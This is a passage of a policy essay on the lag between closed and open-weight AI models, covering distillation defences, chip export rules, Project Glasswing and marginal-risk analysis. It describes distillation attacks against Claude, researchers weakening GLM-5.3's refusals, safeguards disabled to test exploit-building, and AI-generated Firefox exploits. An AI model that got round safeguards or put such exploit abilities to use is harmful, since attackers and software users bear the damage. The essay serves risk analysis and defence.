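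The practice is therefore probably real and common, but nobody has shown how many months of the gap it explains. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to its effect, since DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of Anthropic's February total, yet in April it released one of the strongest open-weight models of the year. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, concludes that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but engineering could still have supplied most of them.

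### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Most of these measures protect Claude's reasoning. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company now keeps reasoning records separate between conversations and accounts, and filters out requests that try to extract them. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's own figure for false alarms, below 0.1%.

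Cutting the data a follower collects by 99% may reduce what it learns by less than that, because it can use its remaining access to get the examples it needs most. Anthropic's figures also come from internal evaluations, and Clubic notes that the company doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

Distillers can switch to other models too. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 2026, a person familiar with Moonshot said the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to exploit. The person said the two companies' safeguards had slowed Moonshot down. Such safeguards can apparently delay a follower, but they can't stop it while comparable models elsewhere are easier to copy.

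### Chips, bought and rented

A follower that can copy less has to do more of the training itself, which requires chips. The United States has required export licences for shipments of Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers responded partly by renting advanced chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to advanced computing power above a threshold roughly equal to 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run across connected sites. Data centres that already provide such access have until 17 February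 2027 to obtain a licence, and the department will decide case by case.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when someone else trains a model on the rented chips and then supplies it to a Chinese company. The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has authority over computing services, since Congress never passed the bill that would have clearly granted that authority.

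The chip rule and the defences against distillation affect different stages of training. Developers first pretrain a model on huge amounts of data to build its basic abilities, then post-train it for particular tasks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the defences to affect post-training soon and the chip rule to affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

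The division may be less clear than Chan suggests. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. If Chinese developers make the same shift, a shortage of chips will hold back their post-training as well.

The Reuters report describes delays at two companies. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to reach twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing power,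 and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

These accounts come from unnamed people and are mostly forecasts. The chip rule took effect too late in November to explain why Z.ai missed its original date. Moonshot's estimate is for a complete loss of overseas access, but the department may grant licences and Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week as the report. It claims that a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

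Chinese chips could eventually fill the shortage, but they have not yet. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, which delayed the model's release (Semafor, *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure*, 2025). Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could later leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions.

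### Published methods and falling costs

When a developer publishes a method, others can use it without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, returned to China from the United States. Qian argues that such moves are uncommon, because of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

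As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. A simple calculation shows how this affects the lag. Suppose that the leader reaches a level today, that a follower has only 1/k of the leader's computing power, and that the amount needed for that level falls by a factor of f each year. The follower can then reach it after t years:

t = ln k / ln f

In an invented example, the computing power needed to reach a given level falls tenfold each year, and the follower has a fifth of the leader's computing power. The follower then catches up with the leader's current level in about eight months. If chip controls halve the follower's computing power, the wait rises to twelve months. The calculation assumes that new methods reach the follower immediately and that its computing power never grows, neither of which is quite true. Distillation would shorten the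 wait by reducing the computing power the follower needs. But the formula shows why a chip shortage lengthens the lag without making it permanent, since the follower eventually reaches the same level as long as this requirement keeps falling.

### Decisions to publish or withhold

A company can also widen the gap even if no developer gets better or worse at building models. If the company with the best open-weight model keeps the weights of its next one private, the open-weight record stops rising, and the closed record may rise the same day.

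Meta is the best-known example of a company changing its release policy. Its Llama 3.1 405B led the open-weight models in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that a year later Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models closed because of "novel safety concerns". DeepSeek had by then released strong open-weight models, which limited the effect on the gap. Meta has since published weights again, with Muse Spark Open. A company's release policy can reverse within about a year, faster than most legislatures could amend a rule based on it.

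OpenAI chose how far its open models would trail its closed ones. According to AI Frontiers, it approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

Chip controls also influence these choices. Mint's 2025 article *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that Chinese developers lacked the chips to serve all their users. Publishing the weights let companies with better access to chips run the models for them. The controls may have slowed the development of Chinese models while giving their developers a reason to publish them.

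When a closed developer restricts its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, only the visible gap narrows. If closed developers slow their research, the real gap narrows too, unless open-weight developers also slow down. Amodei has called for the industry to pace its progress, but he warns, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

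### The nine-month estimate

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months if defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further. It starts from Mozilla's September figure of three to six months for open-weight models. Because the article doesn't say who made the nine-month estimate or how, it is better evidence that people expect the gap to widen than of how wide it will become.

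On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked open-weight model, scores 47. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

A nine-month gap would also be a smaller change than it seems, because CAISI had already put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, before the new defences and the chip rule. The change would look larger against Hugging Face's late-2026 range of two to five months on some benchmarks. The nine-month estimate covers only Chinese models, and the chip rule does not stop Mistral, Amazon or Meta from releasing a better open-weight model.

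Still, a lag of nine months is plausible. The measured lag grows by a month for every month without a better open-weight release, so a lag of six months would reach nine after a three-month pause. If Kimi K4 doesn't appear until mid-2027 and no other developer releases a better open-weight model first, the lag could easily pass nine months. One strong release would shorten it again.

### Whether a wider gap can replace regulation

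Policy helps to set the gap, so a government that bases its rules for open-weight models on the gap can change when those rules apply. It could tighten chip controls, observe that open-weight models had fallen behind, and conclude that they needed no rules. Or it could slow its closed developers for safety reasons, which would narrow the gap and trigger restrictions on open-weight models even though none of them had become more dangerous. If a government lacked such influence over chips, its rules would change with decisions made in Washington.

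There is also no agreed target for the size of the lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies imply that a larger lead is always better. A regulator would face the same question in deciding when open-weight models trail closed ones by enough to be left alone.

The best argument for widening the gap through chip controls is that they affect companies that other rules can't reach. An American law on model releases would not bind Moonshot in Beijing, but Moonshot needs chips that American law controls. Amodei argues that chip controls help indirectly against misuse by hampering the training of models beyond the reach of US law.

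The controls delay the spread of abilities to open-weight models but don't prevent it. If they lengthen the lag from six months to nine, an ability that closed models gain in January reaches open-weight models in October instead of July. Every other ability also arrives three months later than it otherwise would. The controls could keep a dangerous ability out of open-weight models permanently only if the lag kept growing, and falling costs and better Chinese chips would tend to shorten it.

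A wider gap also does nothing about weights that are already public. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. Later chip controls can't take that ability away from people who have downloaded the model. Amodei, who supports widening the gap, also wants regulation that requires safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

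## The case for leaving open models alone while the gap is wide

Seger's remark to Time suggests a simple policy for as long as open-weight models stay well behind. Regulators would watch the closed models and leave the open ones alone. The full argument for this policy runs:

1. A dangerous ability appears in a closed model before any open-weight model has it.
2. The closed model's developer can test for the ability and restrict who uses it.
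3. The lag before an open-weight model catches up is long enough to prepare defences.
4. Somebody uses that time to prepare them.
5. Therefore open-weight models need no rules of their own yet.

Leaving open-weight models alone is attractive because a government can put off the drawbacks of restricting them until it knows what it is guarding against. The argument depends on the adaptation window, the time between when an ability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one.

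### Where the idea of a window comes from

When Time covered Epoch AI's study in November 2024, Epoch's researchers thought policymakers could use the lag to examine new abilities. Earlier that year, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had considered how a society can prepare to limit the harm from an ability that has already spread, whether by preventing harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage. Many other proposals for managing AI risk try to control which abilities developers build and how far those abilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "crucial complement" to such controls.

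Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the window an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The essay responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that terrorists may try to use AI for catastrophic attacks, but doubts that anyone can keep the technology from them indefinitely.

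Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government that wants to know who is closest to building the most powerful AI can watch the few organisations that can afford the largest training runs. She calls this a frontier target. Stopping novices from attacking a power grid is a fixed-capability target, because the government would have to control every system above a set level of ability, and more people can afford such systems each year.

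Toner contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which have not become steadily easier to make with less uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a similar argument in 2026. Nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be enforced only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner would therefore concentrate on using the window well. She would also lengthen it through better forecasts of dangerous abilities and limited efforts to delay their spread. She values the current practice in which frontier models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Her position differs considerably from leaving open models alone, since those efforts could include delaying an open release.

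In its July 2026 analysis of hacking, AISI described the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the most capable closed models. Defenders without access may learn that a danger is coming, but they can't use those models to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

### Whether closed models come first and stay contained

The most capable hacking models in AISI's tests have always been closed. That supports the premise that dangers appear in closed models first, at least for hacking, but the premise could still fail. Toner points out that somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Open-weight developers may also specialise, so a model that trails closed models in general could lead them in hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Chinese laboratories have been tuning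 their open-weight models for security work while some American laboratories slow their releases.

The premise also requires somebody to notice the ability and tell others. If a closed developer doesn't test for it, or keeps the result to itself, outsiders lose some or all of the window.

Keeping a model closed also does not ensure that its developer restricts its use. Two models were behind the jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. That month, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. In June it put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale.

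Widely available closed models can therefore change the balance between attackers and defenders before any open-weight model catches up. In October 2026, several researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *The Hackening* that the maintainers planned to distribute a fix before announcing the flaw, but the secret got out more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. It is unclear how they found it or whether they used AI. But another security team found the same flaw in one evening by asking a frontier model to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP, and a criminal could have given a similar instruction.

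### How long defences take

Whether the lag is long enough depends on the defence. Let D be the number of months a defence takes and L the lag in months. If defenders start work on the day the closed model shows a dangerous ability, the exposure E is the number of months in which an open-weight model has the ability but the defence is not ready:

E = max(0, D − L)

The table applies this to three defences. The 4-month and 7-month lags are the ends of AISI's range for hacking in 2026, and the 12-month lag is Epoch's estimate from 2024.

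| Defence | Time needed | Exposure at a 4-month lag | At 7 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patch for widely used software | 2 months | None | None | None |
| Updates to hospital or industrial systems | 12 months (illustrative) | 8 months | 5 months | None |
| Defence against an engineered virus | 36 months (illustrative) | 32 months | 29 months | 24 months |

The estimate of two months for a software patch comes from figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and security researchers by convention wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. Two months is probably optimistic, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no patch yet, and leaving those out skews the average towards flaws that were easy to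 patch.

The one-year figure for hospital and industrial systems is only an example, but such systems are slow to update. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that much older software, including that in connected devices, has no security team to update it. Some of it can't be patched, so owners would have to replace or disconnect the devices that run it. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to industrial equipment, networked cameras and building controls. Their owners often don't know what they have installed and rarely patch it.

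The three-year figure for biological defence is also illustrative. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called defence against pandemic-level viruses "a multi-year operational task in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring, and a government could probably do some of this within a year. But the slower measures, if they take three years, would have come two years too late even with the 2024 gap of 12 months.

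A single rule based on the gap would treat the cases in the table alike, but the lag affects their exposure differently. For the patch, exposure is zero at all three lags. For the virus, it is at least two years at all three, and tripling the lag from 4 months to 12 reduces it by only a quarter. The lag determines whether there is any exposure only for the hospital and industrial systems, where the defence takes about as long as the longest lag.

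Defenders may also start late, or early if they see the danger coming. If they start s months after the closed model shows the ability, the exposure becomes:

E = max(0, D + s − L)

With a good forecast, defenders can start before the first closed model gains a dangerous capability, which makes s negative. If open models trail by 4 months, defenders would have to start 32 months before the first closed model could help make an engineered virus to avoid any period of exposure. This is why Toner counts the window from the first clear forecast. In 2025 she judged that the window had already opened for AI that can help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do so. A three-year programme that started then would finish in 2028.

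The formula counts months but doesn't measure how much damage attackers do in that time. It also treats each danger separately, though several could arrive together and require the same specialists. Toner is pessimistic about the outcome if several new threats appear within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

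### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

This case assumes that somebody uses the time before open models catch up, and 2026 brought an unusually direct test of that assumption. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic warned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI abilities would probably advance substantially within months.

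Some defenders moved quickly. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in version 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla was well placed to do this because it maintains the code, employs people to fix it and sends updates straight to users.

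Progress was much slower where volunteers maintain the software. By 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real, though they agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, of which 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

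Fixes had not caught up with the findings by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could identify fixes for only 217 of the 37,966 findings then listed on Anthropic's public dashboard, or about 0.6%. Many of the findings were still unchecked, so a fairer comparison is with the roughly 5,100 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, of which about 4% had fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities.

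These numbers understate what the project achieved. Anthropic's count misses some fixes that maintainers make without a public notice, and it covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but that figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some partners, and there is no matching figure for flaws fixed. Schneier objected to an earlier set of results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* because almost none of the flaws had patches and Anthropic would not release the details. He also disputes the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

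Access was also narrow compared with the need. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October the company opened a broader programme that lets security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers apply to use its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

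Governments were quicker to warn about AI-driven cyber threats than to prepare for them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in June that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry over how to measure the risk were hampering preparations. Experts cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expected attackers to benefit from automation two to three years before defenders did. If they are right, the lag between closed and open models in 2026 would be too short for defenders to catch up, as would the longer lag of 2024.

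Defenders therefore did use the window, but mostly to find flaws. A longer lag would have helped maintainers who were short of time, but it would have done less for projects that lacked people to write patches.

### How soon an open-weight model caught up

Anthropic said on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. An open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, reached a similar level on one important test much sooner. Z.ai announced it in mid-August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

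The evidence for this match comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes the results. On ExploitBench, the set of real browser flaws that CAISI also uses, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in raising concern about open-weight rivals, but Z.ai's results also support the match. Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July, though Z.ai and CAISI may have used different set-ups.

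This does not make GLM-5.3 as good as Mythos Preview at hacking in general. The 6-to-7-month lag that Epoch AI measured puts it level with closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, which take many more steps than a single exploit.

Closed models had also advanced by August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. On another test, ExploitGym, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

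GLM-5.3 thus shows how Toner's two kinds of target can diverge, since a steady gap doesn't keep open-weight models below any fixed level of danger. It was well behind the frontier by these scores, so a regulator who left open models alone while the gap was wide might have ignored it. Yet it was about as good at building browser exploits as the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

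Z.ai took its own precautions. Axios reports that it held back the weights for two weeks after the announcement. It also published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and planned to reserve the most sensitive features for approved security partners. Two weeks is about the average time it takes to write one patch, not counting the time users need to install it. Once the weights were public, Anthropic's researchers could weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its other abilities.

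A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, brings the ability closer to individuals. In a post on the need to fix software security, the developer jyn estimates that anyone with "a bit of savings" can run it day and night. jyn says Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, did a lot of good before this happened, but argues that attacks can now run with very little human involvement.

### Fixes that attackers can see before users have them

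Even a quick defence can fail if attackers learn about a flaw from the fix itself. Firefox is open source, so anyone can see a correction to its code before the next version of the browser reaches users. Mozilla ordinarily withholds detailed bug reports for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But a skilled reader can sometimes work out the flaw from the corrected code.

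The Firefox exploits that Epoch reported in October 2026 came from a test of whether GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to attack older versions of the browser. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since its release. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says the model had to identify the security fixes among them and then build a working attack. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The attacks could read files on a computer whose user merely visited a web page.

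All six attacks also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. The six successes are therefore not independent, and the model might have done worse without that flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) adds that the tests took place in a specially prepared environment, and that the results don't mean any user could repeat the attacks.

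Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to make hundreds of fixes to Firefox in the spring, but they did not prevent these attacks in the autumn. The earlier scans may have missed the unpublished flaw, or a programmer may have introduced it later. In either case, defenders have to keep working on a program's security because new flaws and new fixes keep appearing.

The exposure formula has to change once open-weight models have this ability. The lag is then over, and the exposure for each new fix runs from when attackers have built an attack to when the user installs the update. If an attack takes two days to build and a user installs the update 45 days after the fix becomes visible, that user is exposed for 43 days. Software makers can shorten this period, though delaying the next open-weight model does not. Epoch advises them to reduce the time between publishing a fix and delivering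 it.

Closed models create the same danger if their safeguards fail. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn many recent Firefox and Windows patches into attacks, and that the company's publicly available models could too, though less often, when their safeguards were turned off. Human attackers are already fast. A researcher at the security company Dream told Axios that his team had watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then aim it at government customers.

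By late October, some people who had been relaxed about these risks were reconsidering. After a wave of critical disclosures that people were calling "Black October", the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He accepts that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, and expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. The disclosures don't show that open-weight models caused the attacks, and the best-documented discovery, in PHP, came from a closed model.

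### How early the rules would have to be ready

The conclusion that open-weight models need no rules "yet" assumes that a government can introduce rules in time once it sees the need. Legislation usually takes longer than open-weight models take to catch up. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A government that worked at this speed, and started only when a closed model showed a dangerous ability, would finish more than three years after open-weight models had caught up, even if they trailed by 12 months, as they did in 2024.

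Governments can act faster in an emergency, as the United States did with its order on Claude Fable 5. But they would have to issue an emergency order on an open-weight model before its developer published the weights, which would have given them two weeks in the case of GLM-5.3.

A supporter of waiting could answer that a government can write the law in advance and bring it into force only when tests find a dangerous ability. This would keep much of the benefit of leaving open-weight models alone, since harmless ones would face no restrictions. The government could still use the lag to estimate how soon an open-weight model will have the ability, but it would have to test open-weight models for that ability even while the gap is wide.

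## How the gap changes the risk that an open release adds

Testing can show that an open-weight model can write exploits, but not how many more attacks will follow if the developer publishes the weights, because attackers may already have a tool that is just as good. Policymakers therefore often ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools allow. The gap affects marginal risk because closed models are among those existing tools.

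### What counts as marginal

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for assessing the risk that open models add. They thought researchers disagreed about open models partly because their comparisons differed. For example, a language model may describe a dangerous virus accurately, but so do many websites. In their method, an analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties.

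A review of seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, found the analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that these studies did not demonstrate an added risk, not that the dangers were unreal.

Their two trial analyses reached opposite results. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had scanning tools and defenders could use the same models. They wrote this in February 2024 and expected such answers to change as models improved. For sexual images of people who have not consented, they found a considerable marginal risk. People were fine-tuning open image models to depict a particular person, and a non-expert could run the fine-tuned model on a laptop or even a phone. These models are tiny compared with frontier language models, so this harm does not depend on the gap.

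The United States government adopted the idea in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The report's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from smaller models and from technology other than AI, such as search engines. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from weights that are already public.

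Bengio and colleagues define this added risk more loosely, as the extent to which a release raises risk beyond that from existing models or other technologies. The analyst must then choose which existing models to count, and that choice can determine the result.

### One release, several baselines

Suppose that 1,000 people with little training each try once to break into a company's network. The numbers in this example are invented. Without AI, 20 of them succeed. With the best existing open-weight model, 100 succeed. With the best closed model, 200 would succeed if it had no safeguards, but its safeguards stop 90% of attackers from using it. A developer now wants to publish an open-weight model that would let 180 attackers succeed.

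| What attackers already have | Successes before the release | Successes after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 180 | 160 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| The closed model with its safeguards on | 38 | 182 | 144 |
| The closed model and the existing open-weight model | 110 | 182 | 72 |
| The closed model, if its safeguards always fail | 200 | 200 | 0 |

When the closed model is the only AI available, 100 attackers get past its safeguards and 20 of them succeed. The other 900 work without AI, and 18 of them succeed, which makes 38 in all. After the release, those 900 can use the new open-weight model, and 162 of them succeed.

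The same release therefore adds anything from 0 to 160 successful attacks. Attackers in 2026 have access to both kinds of model, so the most realistic baseline is the one that includes both. On that baseline, the added risk is:

added risk = s × (n − o)

Here s is the share of attackers that the closed model's safeguards stop, n is the number of successes with the new open-weight model, and o is the number with the best existing open-weight model. In the example, s × (n − o) = 0.9 × (180 − 100) = 72.

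A release narrows the gap between open and closed models by n − o successful attacks, so the added risk depends on how much the release narrows the gap, not directly on how wide the gap is. A model that raises open-weight ability from 100 successes to 180 adds 72 attacks whether the best closed model stands at 200 or at 400.

The width of the gap limits how much risk one release can add. If a new open-weight model is no better than the best closed one, it can at most close the whole gap, which in the example would add 90 attacks. A release that suddenly closes a wide gap could add more risk than any other, which is a reason to keep testing open-weight models while they are far behind.

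The formula leaves out defenders' responses and treats all attackers alike. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should describe the attacker before testing, and suggests recording technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state hacking unit has a different baseline from a lone beginner because it can do more without AI and can more easily get around a closed service's controls.

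### Why a narrow gap supports opposite conclusions

When the gap is narrow, a supporter of open release can argue that a new open-weight model adds little risk because a closed model already offers the same ability. An opponent can reply that the open-weight model offers it without refusals, monitoring or account bans. Both points are valid, and how much risk the release adds depends on s, the share of attackers that closed models' safeguards stop. If s is close to zero, the release adds little risk, but if s is close to one, it gives nearly every attacker an ability they could not get before.

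The evidence on s is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since safeguards on hosted models often fail. Providers also have trouble telling attackers looking for software flaws from defenders doing the same. In OpenAI's hacking tests in 2025, its closed model o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. These were training exercises, which a model has little reason to refuse, but the low rate suggests that refusals alone would have stopped few people. But Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says in *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* (The Straits Times) that Western models' guardrails take "a lot more effort to bypass" than DeepSeek's.

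Better safeguards on closed models also raise the marginal risk of an open release, even though the open-weight model itself is the same. If the safeguards in the example stopped only half of attackers, the release would add 40 attacks instead of 72. The total would still be higher with the weaker safeguards, at 190 attacks compared with 182.

NTIA asked the government to track the lag, which it called the "policymaking runway", to see how quickly officials would have to respond. It also wanted independent or government audits of some closed models, because what they can do is a good sign of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. However, it did not propose rules that depended on the length of the lag. It found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to gather evidence, compare it with thresholds and act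 if the risks outweighed the benefits.

NTIA's emphasis on closed models partly addresses a problem the agency identified. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may appear only after the developer has released them. Testing more capable closed models provides some evidence earlier. But NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

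### Small steps that add up

Suppose a regulator compares each new model only with the last open-weight one, and permits any release that adds no more than 20 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. If attackers start with 20 successes per 1,000, nine releases that each add the full 20 would bring them to 200, ten times as many. The regulator would have approved each release without deciding whether the total was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable.

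This problem, often compared to a ratchet, is worse when many developers release models in quick succession, because each can cite a competitor's model as its baseline. Small improvements can add up to a large one. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored only 3.4 points above Kimi K2.5, but seven steps of that size would cover the distance from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5. Using closed models as the baseline does not solve the problem, because they keep improving too.

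A supporter of judging releases by marginal risk can reply that blocking one may achieve little. If attackers already succeed in 180 of every 1,000 attempts with published models, blocking a release that would raise this to 182 prevents only two successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, and the public loses any benefits the model would have brought. Most of the risk came from earlier releases, which nobody can withdraw. Defenders against these attacks may also adapt between releases, in which case the total risk is smaller than the sum of the increases measured at each release.

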